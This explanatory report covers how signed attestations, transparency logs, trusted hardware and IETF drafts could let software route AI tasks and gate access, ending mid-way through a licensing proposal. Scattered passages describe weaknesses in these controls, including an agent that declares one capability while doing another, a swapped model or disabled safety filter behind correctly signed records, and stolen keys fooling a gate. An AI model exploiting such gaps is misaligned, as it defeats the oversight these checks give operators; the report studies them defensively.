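# Using signed safety attestations to route AI workloads and control access

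## What a signed statement about an AI system contains

A safety attestation is a digitally signed, machine-readable statement about an AI system. It might record which model ran, which test it took or what score it got. Software can check the signature and read the contents, so it can use the statement to make decisions that would otherwise need a person. A router could use attestations to choose which model or agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) receives a task. An access gate could use them to decide whether to give a system data, tools or permission to run. For instance, a hospital's access gate could withhold patient records from any agent that lacks a statement the hospital accepts.

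Most of the techniques are older than today's AI systems. Web browsers, for example, have long used signed certificates to tell a bank's site from an imitation. The attempt to agree on a common format for signed statements about AI agents is recent. In June 2026 the security company OPAQUE introduced a format called TRACE, developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and in August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would govern the format on behalf of the industry. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* describes a fictional payments agent, and several of its fields hold strings such as "sha256:a3f8d2c1...", which take a little cryptography to understand.

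### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short string computed from a file by a fixed mathematical procedure. SHA-256, the procedure used for the string above, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, or work back from the hash to the file. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the model, and anyone who later has a copy can check whether it is the same one. The comparison shows only whether two models are identical, so a model that differs in one weight out of billions looks as different as an unrelated model.

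A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer generates a matched pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a statement *m*, the signer computes σ = Sign(private key, Hash(*m*)). Anyone can run Verify(public key, Hash(*m*), σ), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced σ for exactly that statement. Changing even a comma makes the check fail. However, a thief who copies the private key can make signatures that pass the same check.

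A public key is only a number, so a stranger cannot tell whose it is without something like a certificate. A certificate is an attestation that a named party, the issuer, makes about a named subject and signs with its key, with a scope and an expiry date. The relying party is the person or software that relies on the issuer's word and acts on the certificate. On the web, a certificate typically ties a public key to a site's name, but the same form can carry other claims. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a web standard for digital credentials, breaks each claim into a subject, a property and a value. In its example, the subject is a person called Pat, the property is "alumni of" and the value is Example University. For an AI system, the subject could be a model's hash, the property a benchmark and the value a score. A relying party keeps a list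 of the issuers whose keys it accepts, and an issuer can revoke, or withdraw, a certificate before it expires.

### Transparency logs

An issuer can sign one statement for a regulator and a contradictory one for a customer. A transparency log, a public, append-only record in which later changes can be detected, makes this much harder to hide. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a general design for using such a log. When the issuer's signed statement is submitted, the log's operator checks the signature and applies the log's admission rules, then adds the statement and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is there. A relying party can check the receipt without contacting the log.

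The proof stays small because the log can arrange its hashes in a tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash remains. Altering any old entry would change the root. To show that an entry belongs to a log of eight entries, the operator supplies three other hashes, and the relying party combines them with the entry's own hash to recompute the root. A log of a million entries requires only twenty.

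Issuers can still keep an awkward statement out of the log, so Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a log they trust.

### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A processor can also sign a report of the software loaded in its trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated by hardware. Even the machine's operating system cannot freely read or alter what runs inside, so a cloud company hosting a program cannot tamper with it unnoticed. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere obtains the report and checks it.

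*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the procedure to let a developer prove, without revealing the agent, that a public safety filter ran on the agent's reply. When the filter program loads, the TEE computes its hash, called the measurement, *m*. The program takes a user's message *x*, runs the agent and the filter, and produces a reply *r*. It then requests a report that contains *m* and a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The platform signs the report with a protected key whose certificate leads back to the platform's maker. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with a hash computed from the published program, and recomputes *d* from the message and the reply.

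Jin and colleagues then tested their system against tampering. They altered a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the reply in another 100, and the check caught every change. Running inside the TEE made the filter and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower.

Because the agent in this experiment called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, the measurement covered only the program that made the call, not the model. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, notes that the report describes the software at launch and does not show whether an attacker compromised it afterwards. It calls the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends on trust in the hardware vendor, the quality of the TEE and an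 up-to-date list of approved software.

Availability is a more immediate limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell TEE machines, but their services for renting out models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, do not offer TEE-protected model runs.

A zero-knowledge proof is meant to achieve a similar result using mathematics alone. The party that ran a computation proves that a model with a given hash produced a particular output from a particular input, and others can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs for model runs as orders of magnitude slower.

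The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, which the IETF published in January 2023. It goes by the name RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS, and it is an informational document, not a formal internet standard. It defines three main roles:

- The attester is the system in question. It produces evidence, such as measurements of its software.
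- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and with a policy, then signs a verdict, the attestation result.
- The relying party applies its own rule to that verdict and decides what to allow.

Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a passport. The citizen is the attester, the passport office is the verifier, and the immigration desk is the relying party. The desk does not need to understand birth certificates from every town, and in the same way a relying party that trusts one verifier does not need to interpret reports from every make of chip. One party can hold several roles, as the user did in the safety-filter experiment by checking the report and then acting on it. (Readers who move between the two documents should note that Sporny and colleagues use "verifier" for what RATS calls the relying party.)

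### Five kinds of claim

With this machinery an issuer can sign any sentence at all. The sentences that matter for routing and access fall into five kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a relying party can check at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|
| Operator claim: who operates the system | "Example Bank runs this payments agent." | Whether the agent can sign a fresh random number with the bank's key |
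| File claim: which files it consists of | "This model consists of these twelve files, with these hashes." | Whether the files to hand give the same hashes |
| Runtime claim: what software ran | "A program with this measurement produced this reply inside a TEE." | Whether the hardware's signature is valid and the measurement matches |
| Test claim: what a test measured | "The model with this hash gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on this test." | Whether the test record is authentic and the running model has the same hash |
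| Behaviour claim: how the system will act | "This agent will not send customer data outside the bank." | Only who signed the promise |

The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains the first three. It has a network identity for the agent, a hash of the model's weights, a TEE measurement, a hash of the policy in force and a hash of the agent's three tool calls. It also has a verifier's verdict and a link to a log entry, but no field for a test score or future behaviour.

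Tools for file claims are already in use. The signed statement that *model-signing 1.1.1* produces is essentially a list of file paths, each with its hash. The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that backs the tool, argues that signing matters because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. Meiklejohn et al. (2025) warn in *Position* that an attacker may replace the model with a malicious one between training and deployment. A file claim does not prove which model is answering, though. OPAQUE said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that holding the weights does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified. Proving that requires a runtime claim.

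For test claims, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in which a model's owner loads its secret weights into a TEE and an auditor loads its secret test questions. The TEE runs the test, signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score, and the record goes into a transparency log. When a user sends a prompt, a TEE confirms that the model it has loaded has the audited hash and attaches a report linking the reply to the score. The 2.4 percent in the table comes from this experiment, in which a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 prompts from a toxicity test. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced under 2 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with TEE support to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

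Claims about behaviour are also common, but mostly in weaker forms. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents find and delegate tasks to one another, has each agent publish an "agent card" declaring its skills. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) notes that an agent can declare one capability and execute another, and that nothing in the chain of delegation detects the mismatch.

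### Authorship, truth and prediction

A valid signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the claim is true. The standard by Sporny and colleagues defines verification to exclude any judgement about the truth of the contents. In the transparency-log standard, Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, intentionally or by mistake, and that registering a statement proves only who produced it. A company could sign and log the statement "our agent never leaks data", and it would pass every cryptographic check even if the agent leaked data daily.

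How much this matters depends on the claim. For a runtime claim, the hardware takes the measurement, so a developer who wants to lie must defeat the TEE or steal its key. Running a test inside a TEE protects the score in a similar way, although the auditor still chooses the questions. For an operator claim, or a test run on an ordinary computer, the relying party depends on the issuer's honesty and care. Even then, whether the bank operates the agent or the model got the score is already settled when the issuer signs.

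A signed statement lets a relying party check claims about the operator, files, runtime and tests at the moment of use, given some trust in the issuer or the chip. The RATS document (Birkholz et al.) notes that a system can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a relying party can only insist on evidence recent enough for its purpose.

Unlike a test claim, which covers a finite list of inputs the model has already answered, a behaviour claim predicts how the model will respond to inputs nobody has sent yet. No hash can include those answers, and no processor can have measured them. Adding a probability ("in fewer than one case in a thousand") still leaves the claim a prediction, because the number depends on future inputs resembling the tested ones. A relying party could wait and inspect each action as the agent attempts it, but it would then be judging the action itself rather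 than relying on the claim.

A record of a test result is easily confused with a prediction about future behaviour. A driving licence records that its holder passed a test, while the car-hire firm predicts that the holder will drive safely when it hands over the keys. Likewise, when an access gate admits a model because of a test score, whoever wrote the gate's rule is predicting how the model will behave, even if the certificate contains only accurate records.

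Which of these claims software should act on depends on the decision. A router can use a test score to pick a model for translating a menu with little risk. Someone who sets an access gate to open a payment system to any agent with the right certificate is relying on conduct that nobody has yet observed, and has to decide whether records of identity, software and past tests are enough to justify it.

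## How a router or access gate acts on an attestation

An access gate usually leaves raw measurements to a verifier and applies a rule of its own to the verdict. In the RATS document, Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to any computer not known to be in a good state. Suppose an outside company runs an AI agent inside a TEE, and the agent asks a hospital for a record. The exchange would go like this:

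1. The hospital's gate replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TEE signs evidence containing the nonce and a measurement of the agent's software. Because of the nonce, the company cannot reuse a report from before its last update.
3. A verifier checks the evidence against its list of approved software and signs an attestation result.
4. The gate checks that the result is recent and comes from a verifier it trusts, then applies the hospital's policy.
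5. The gate sends the record or refuses. It can also settle for something in between, such as releasing part of the record, and a router can send the task to another system.

In this exchange, the verifier's owner decides which software counts as approved, and the hospital decides what approved software may do. Birkholz and colleagues explain why both sets of rules are needed: a company may want only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a hospital has no reason to open its records to every agent that runs approved software.

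The verdict can reach the gate in two ways. In the passport model, which the previous section described, the agent collects its verdict in advance and shows it to each gate. In the background-check model, the agent gives its raw evidence to the gate, which forwards it to the verifier for a verdict. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks of background checks. The verifier may have to answer a query from every gate, each gate has to wait for the answer, and the evidence may expose details that the agent's operator wants to keep private. A passport avoids these problems but may be out of date by the time the agent shows it.

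The draft "Attestation Results for Secure Interactions" (AR4SI) proposes a compromise in which the verifier issues a new verdict at regular intervals and the TEE signs the latest one together with a nonce from the gate. The gate can then work out how old the verdict is. If the verdict is too old or its age is uncertain, the gate treats it as empty.

A request can fail because the verifier rejects the evidence or because the verdict does not satisfy the gate's policy. It can also fail because the verifier is offline, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the agent. Whoever writes the policy has to decide in advance whether to admit requests during an outage. Refusing them all would leave a hospital's doctors without the service, but admitting them would give attackers a reason to cause outages.

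### The four verdict tiers

Chipmakers use different forms of evidence, and a gate that had to process them all would be hard to write. AR4SI reduces a verdict to at most eight claims about a machine. They cover its identity, configuration, loaded programs, files and hardware, whether outsiders can see its memory or its stored secrets, and whether its data comes from attested sources. The verifier gives each claim a whole number from −128 to 127, which falls into one of four tiers.

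| Tier | Standard values | Values for private use | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | – | The verifier reaches no conclusion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The verifier vouches for this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a cause for concern |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

For loaded programs, a value of 2 means the machine has loaded only approved ones. A 33 means the verifier does not recognise something in memory, and a 96 means memory contains something the verifier rejects. If several values apply, the verifier must give one from the worst tier.

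All eight claims concern the platform, so a medical model that invents diagnoses would receive the same verdicts as a careful one if both ran as approved software on the same kind of machine.

Voit and colleagues also suggest a rule for the gate. The gate first discards any claim that it does not accept from this verifier or that the hardware cannot support. It then admits the system if every mandatory claim is affirming and no disqualifying claim is contraindicated. A result of "warning" or "none" therefore blocks a system only if it falls on a mandatory claim. If the gate's owner forgot to mark any claim as mandatory, the gate would admit a machine about which the verifier had concluded nothing.

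A companion draft, *EAT Attestation Results*, or EAR (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), defines the signed message that carries the verdict. The message identifies the verifier's software and the time of issue, and can include an expiry time. It can also give an overall status, which must be no better than the worst individual claim. In one of the draft's examples, a device scores 2 for both identity and hardware but 96 for its programs, so its status is "contraindicated".

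A gate can still be misled if it reads only the overall status. In another example in the draft, a machine and a confidential program running on it both receive the status "affirming", but the verifier's approval of the program covers only its identity. Fossati and colleagues explain that a platform's verifier may have no reference values for the code of the programs the platform hosts, and they leave it to the relying party to complete the appraisal. If the program were an AI agent, a gate that read only the status would admit it without anyone having compared its code with an approved version. The draft therefore recommends keeping the individual claims in the message.

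The draft includes a sample policy for Open Policy Agent, a popular program for evaluating access rules. The policy checks the signature against a list of trusted verifiers, tests whether the status equals "affirming" and extracts the individual claims. A comment marks where the gate's owner should add further conditions. Veraison, an open-source verifier project, has written software for producing and reading EAR messages. Fossati and colleagues rate this software as alpha or pre-alpha quality.

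### Nine verdicts from two questions

An affirming verdict on the machine does not show that anyone authorized the agent to act. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes checking the machine and the authorization together. The agent's software keeps a signed record of each action, who approved it and its outcome. Sokolov points out that this record comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt. If an operator swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the record can still be complete and correctly signed. The proposal therefore ties each record to hardware evidence about the platform that produced it.

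Each action then receives two verdicts. The permission verdict is authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is incomplete or ambiguous, indeterminate. The platform verdict is attested, contested or expired. An affirming AR4SI result becomes "attested", and a warning or contraindicated result that contradicts the reference values becomes "contested". "Expired" covers stale evidence and lapsed keys, which the AR4SI tiers do not describe. A cautious gate could respond to the nine possible pairs as follows.

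| | Attested | Contested | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Proceed | Stop and investigate the platform | Ask for new evidence |
| **Unauthorised** | Refuse | Refuse and investigate | Refuse |
| **Indeterminate** | Ask for proof of approval | Refuse and investigate | Ask for both |

Sokolov thinks the most interesting failure is an action that is authorised but contested. The agent's records are in order, but the hardware shows that the platform was not the one the operator claimed. An ordinary audit of those records would miss this.

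The scheme has no column for an AR4SI result of "none", so a gate would need a separate rule for it. The pairs are also better suited to reviewing an action afterwards than to deciding whether to allow it, because the record includes the action's outcome. A gate could still use them by checking the approval and the platform before the action and adding the outcome afterwards.

Sokolov tested the idea on one workstation, using software that imitates a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. One of the chip's registers held a placeholder for the model's measurement. For each action, the test program hashed the outcome together with a new nonce, and the imitation chip signed the hash along with its register values. The check labeled a normal run "attested". It returned "contested" when Sokolov changed the register, as if someone had swapped the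 model, and "expired" when Sokolov replayed an old report against a new nonce. It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine report.

Every action in the test was authorised, so it covered three of the nine pairs. The test used no real security chip, model file or full verifier. It shows that the steps work together, but does not measure how well they would withstand an attacker with access to the hardware.

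### Fields for AI systems

None of AR4SI's eight claims specifies a model, a training set or a test score. Several proposals would add such fields, and they differ in how much of that information a gate could check on its own.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes a hash of the model's weights and architecture, along with fields for the training dataset's identifier, the countries of training, the agent's data-retention policy and the services it may call. Another field gives the privacy parameter epsilon, which limits how much any one person's data could have influenced the model (a smaller number means stronger privacy). An agent that uses several models can list each with its own hash.

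A gate can compare the model hash with a measurement taken when the model loads. A TEE that loads a finished model cannot observe where the developer trained it or on what data, so the gate relies on whoever signed those fields. The retention policy gives even weaker assurance, since "none" is a promise about what the operator will do with the data later.

Many agents call a model that another company hosts, so they have no weights to hash. For these agents, Messous and colleagues suggest a model identifier that the verifier can match against a statement from the provider. The gate then relies on the provider's claim that the named model is the one answering.

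*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding a trust level from 0 to 4 to X.509 certificates, the type that websites use. An agent at level 0 may only read and monitor. Level 1 adds searching and summarising, level 2 adds sending messages and changing data, and level 3 adds making payments. Level 4 covers actions such as deleting data or deploying software, each of which needs a person's approval. Before acting on a request, the relying party must check the certificate's chain of signatures, expiry date and revocation status. It must then check that the agent's level and its listed capabilities cover the action.

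The levels record how much authority someone has granted the agent. Level 2 requires additional verification, which may include screening the agent's owner against sanctions lists. Level 3 requires the owner's explicit authorisation for financial operations. No level requires a test of how the agent behaves, and the issuer need not confirm that the listed capabilities are semantically correct. If the capability list is empty, only the trust level restricts the agent, so a gate that treats the blank field as "no permissions" applies the rule incorrectly. Sharif advises against leaving the list empty in production.

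*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity system for agents whose credentials can include a test score. It is built on the Verifiable Credentials standard from the previous section. An issuer runs a benchmark on the agent and signs a credential containing the result. The sample credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents, along with a link to the full report and a hash of the dataset. When two agents meet, one sends a nonce and the other returns its credentials, signed with its own key. The first agent checks that signature and the nonce. It also checks that each credential has not expired, belongs to the agent presenting it and has a valid signature from an issuer on the first agent's trusted list.

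The sample score is the average of four others: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using a shopping site, 0.68 for operating a computer and 0.89 for lateral thinking. A router that checked only the average against a threshold of 0.75 would accept this agent for operating a computer, its weakest skill.

A more serious limitation for routing is that the credential's subject is the agent's identifier, which points to a key, and the sample contains no hash of the model. An operator could replace the model, keep the key and still present the old score. In Xu and colleagues' design, the issuer checks the model when granting the credential by looking for a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) in the agent's text. At each later meeting, the other agent can set a short task to confirm that the agent is online and its tools work, but an operator who had switched to a different competent model could still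 pass.

Xu and colleagues ran AgentDID on an Ethereum test network. Each operation took seconds and cost less than a dollar in network fees. The results do not show whether agents with higher scores did better work.

### The standing of the drafts

AgentDID is a research paper, while the other formats in this section are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it has no official standing. Each version is valid for at most six months and, under the IETF's standard notice, should be cited only as "work in progress". A working group, the IETF's unit for developing a standard, has adopted AR4SI and EAR, but the proposals specific to AI agents come from individuals. An earlier proposal of this kind, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), would have let an agent attest to its functional and reasoning abilities, but it lapsed after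 a single version.

| Draft | What it would standardise | Backing | Printed expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voit and colleagues (AR4SI) | Eight claims in four tiers | Working group | 19 November 2026 |
| Fossati and colleagues (EAR) | The signed message carrying a verdict | Working group | 27 November 2026 |
| Messous and colleagues | Model hash, training data and other AI fields | Individuals | 27 August 2026 |
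| Sharif | Trust level from 0 to 4 | Individual | 26 January 2027 |
| Huang | Statements of an agent's abilities | Individual | Archived in December 2025 |

Of these five versions, only Sharif's had not expired by early December 2026. Work can continue after a version expires. The previous version of AR4SI, Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2025), expired in February 2026, and a new one followed in May. A hospital that built its gate on any of these formats today would have to expect the fields to change.

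### A worked example: the hospital gateway

Suppose a hospital uses a gateway to choose which of three AI models will summarise a patient's record. Each model has a certificate from a testing laboratory. The certificate gives the model's hash, an expiry date and a score, which is the percentage of 500 test summaries in which doctors found no clinically important error. For this task the hospital requires a score above 90. All the names and numbers in this example are invented.

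The gateway admits a model only if it passes six checks:

1. The signature on the certificate is valid.
2. The hospital trusts this issuer for this kind of claim.
3. The hash in the certificate equals the hash of the running model.
4. The certificate has not expired.
5. The issuer has not revoked the certificate.
6. The score is above the threshold for the task.

The third check uses information from outside the certificate, which the gateway gets by remote attestation. The evidence includes the hash of the weights loaded in the machine's TEE. If a vendor hosts its model without a TEE, the gateway has no hash to compare, so the check fails.

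On the morning of 5 December 2026, the gateway finds the following.

| Check | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Issuer trusted for test scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Certified hash / running hash | 7c1e… / 7c1e… | 52ab… / **e90d…** | 1f88… / 1f88… |
| 4. Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| 5. Not revoked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
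| 6. Score (must exceed 90) | 94 | 97 | **86** |
| Decision | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |

The gateway sends the record to model A. Model B has the best score, but the laboratory gave that score to a model with a different hash. The vendor may have updated model B since the test. The current version may be better or worse than the one tested, so the gateway does not use model B until the laboratory tests it again.

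Model C is the model that the laboratory tested, and its certificate is valid, but its score is too low for this task. If the hospital required a score of only 80 for drafting appointment letters, and accepted the same test as relevant, the gateway could send that work to model C. If no model passed, the gateway could queue the record for a member of staff.

The second check depends on the kind of claim because an issuer can be reliable on one subject and not on another. The hospital might accept a chip maker's signature on a measurement but not on a medical test score. AR4SI has a similar step, in which the gate discards claims it does not accept from a particular verifier.

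The first five checks establish that the certificate is genuine, current and about the model now running, and software can answer each with a definite yes or no. Only the sixth concerns the model's behaviour. It is also easy to compute, since 94 is greater than 90, but it relies on a prediction of the kind described in the previous section. If the hospital's patients resemble the 500 test cases, about 6 in every 100 of model A's summaries will contain an important error, and the certificate does not identify which ones.

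Neither of the two detailed checklists above includes all six checks. Sharif's covers signatures, expiry and revocation, but has no test score and no comparison of model hashes. AgentDID's covers the signature, issuer and expiry date and can carry a score, but it compares the agent's identifier instead of the model's hash and has no revocation step. A hospital that wanted this gateway would have to combine parts of several proposals.

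### What is in use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies a rule of this type on a large scale. Apple announced the service in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Each server attests to the software it is running, and the phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public transparency log can read it. The phone is both the relying party and the access gate, and it refuses to send data to a server that fails this check. The rule protects the user's privacy by controlling which software sees the request, but it does not use a certified score for the quality or safety of the model's answers.

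Other gates control which models may load. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes one for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Each model comes with a signed bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components and their licences. Before loading a model, the cluster checks the operator's signature on the model and on the bill, then reads the licence. In one test, it refused a model signed with a trusted key because the bill listed the licence as GPL version 3 and the site allowed only the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences.

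Mikhalev repeats the test daily and after every change to the code, using one model that the cluster should admit and six that it should refuse. In a run on 18 October 2026, the cluster decided correctly on all seven and gave the correct reason for every refusal. The setup is a published reference design, so the results show that the rule works as written but not how many organisations use one like it. The cluster takes the licence from the signed bill, so it would admit a model whose bill named the wrong licence.

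The gate can also protect the model from the customer who runs it. OPAQUE, the company behind TRACE, has released the Weight Custody Manifest for developers whose valuable models run on customers' machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The customer's system requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, the program that holds the decryption key. The processor and, if necessary, the graphics chip return evidence tied to that challenge and to the software running. If the evidence passes, the broker encrypts the key so that only that system can use it.

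OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But the standard is still a developer preview. Pogorelec notes that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and that its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. An attacker who extracted a signing key from the hardware could fool the broker.

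These three gates check the identity of software, a declared licence and the state of a machine. None is a production router that chooses a model because an issuer has certified the model's behaviour. AgentDID comes closer because its credentials carry a benchmark score, but Xu and colleagues have tried it only on a test network.

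## The case for certificates as licences to operate

When a regulator wants to know whether a hospital may use a particular AI system, the developer may have published a model card describing the model's training and tests, and an auditor may have written a report, but neither document includes a yes-or-no decision. Advocates of licensing want an authority to weigh the evidence, decide, and sign the decision as a certificate. An access gate could then enforce it without reassessing the evidence.

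*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues at length for treating certificates as licences to operate. A company can follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework in full and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a power grid, because the framework sets no thresholds. ISO certification shows that a company followed the right procedures. Auditors use methods that are hard to compare, and a system that passes an audit can still be used illegally. Saparning wants an answer to the narrower question of whether a particular system may operate in a particular setting, for a particular purpose and under particular conditions.

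Insurers could use the same answer to cover only certified systems. An uncertified system would then be too risky to run, and Saparning expects this to enforce safety more effectively than regulation alone. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies, whose premiums largely don't account for it. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that certification has already helped one company get insurance. The voice company ElevenLabs obtained cover for its agents after a certification process with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. However, AIUC also wrote the standard and issues the certificates, a conflict of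 interest that *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* discusses.

A decision before deployment can also prevent expensive errors. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial run of an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Simulated tests exposed the setting. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the software vendor, would have been liable for a missed match.

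Some advocates compare licensing to the encrypted web. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* is a user's post on Futurium, a forum that the European Commission hosts, and does not state the Commission's position. According to the post, web users once had to trust whoever ran the network. With HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, a browser does not proceed without a valid certificate. The post proposes a similar requirement for AI systems, although it calls for checking each output just before it takes effect instead of licensing a system in advance.

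HTTPS shows that software can enforce a certificate rule on a huge scale with no person involved. But the browser only confirms that it has reached the named site over an encrypted connection. It does not check whether the shop at that address will send the goods, and a licence for an AI system would have to cover something much closer to the shop's conduct.

### Permission to fly and permission to treat

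Aviation is a better comparison, because an aircraft's certificate concerns safety. The US federal regulation *§ 91.203 Civil aircraft* (eCFR) bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft without a current airworthiness certificate on board. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace the requirement to a 1926 law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a certificate once it finds the aircraft eligible and in a condition for safe operation, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft* describes the certificate as authorisation to operate.

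The FAA's *Standard Airworthiness Certificates* states that the certificate remains valid only while the aircraft matches its approved design and the owner maintains it properly. A gate that compares a model's hash with the certified one performs a similar check. The hash check is cruder because it shows only that something has changed, while an engineer can often judge whether a replacement part affects safety.

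Saparning also praises the commercial position of companies that help run certification, and gives Boeing as an example. Boeing's record only partly supports this. The FAA stopped letting the company issue certificates for its own 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, after two crashes, and did not fully restore that power until July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Saparning's claim that AI has no such gate is too strong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the FDA found them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. AI software changes often, so a 2022 law lets manufacturers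 agree a plan for certain changes in advance. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so its long experience of licensing AI includes little with the sort of model behind today's agents.

European law also provides more of what Saparning calls for than the paper acknowledges. According to the European Commission's *Article 47*, the provider of a high-risk system must sign a machine-readable declaration that the system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. However, the provider is vouching for its own system and does not need a separate declaration for each hospital that uses it. According to WunderGraph's *AI governance*, the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

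Vietnam is closer to a licensing regime. Its AI law requires an assessment before anyone deploys a high-risk system, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. A government list in force since August 2026 specifies which systems need third-party certification before use, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. For the most advanced general models, *Certified Safe* (2024) recommended that governments seriously consider requiring approval, but listed several preparations they should make first.

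### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

Saparning's own proposal, published in January 2026, is the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS). The thing it licenses is a deployment, which Saparning writes as

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

The letters stand for the model (M), the data it learns from and works on (D), the actions available to the system (A), human supervision (H), the technical controls, including shutdown (C), and the intended use (U). An authority assesses S under the law of a jurisdiction J. A model that drafts appointment letters and orders drugs would therefore be part of two deployments, and could have a licence for one but not the other.

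Each deployment receives five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval:

- Risk (R) is the expected probability and severity of harm.
- Alignment (A) is how far the system's behaviour conforms to human goals, professional norms and regulations.
- Externality (E) is the size of effects on third parties, such as discrimination and lost jobs.
- Control (C) is how reliably people can override or stop the system.
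- Auditability (T) is how complete and trustworthy its records are.

The letters A and C have different meanings here from those in the deployment formula. The decision rule is

approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, otherwise deny

where τ is the threshold that the jurisdiction sets for that field of use. The policy can also set a different threshold for each score, in which case every score has to reach its own. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each confidence interval must clear the threshold too, so an uncertain estimate counts against the applicant.

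Using the minimum prevents strength in one area from making up for weakness in another. Saparning compares this to a mechanically sound aircraft grounded because its paperwork is deficient. Policies for low-risk office systems could use a weighted average instead, and those for national security could put control and auditability first.

Before scoring begins, software checks that the applicant has supplied every type of evidence the policy demands, such as the results of attempted attacks, records of where the data came from and a monitoring plan. If something is missing, the authority denies the application or passes it to a person. After scoring, the evidence, test results, scores and decision go into an audit package. The certificate itself contains:

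- the deployment's identifier and permitted scope
- the version of the policy applied
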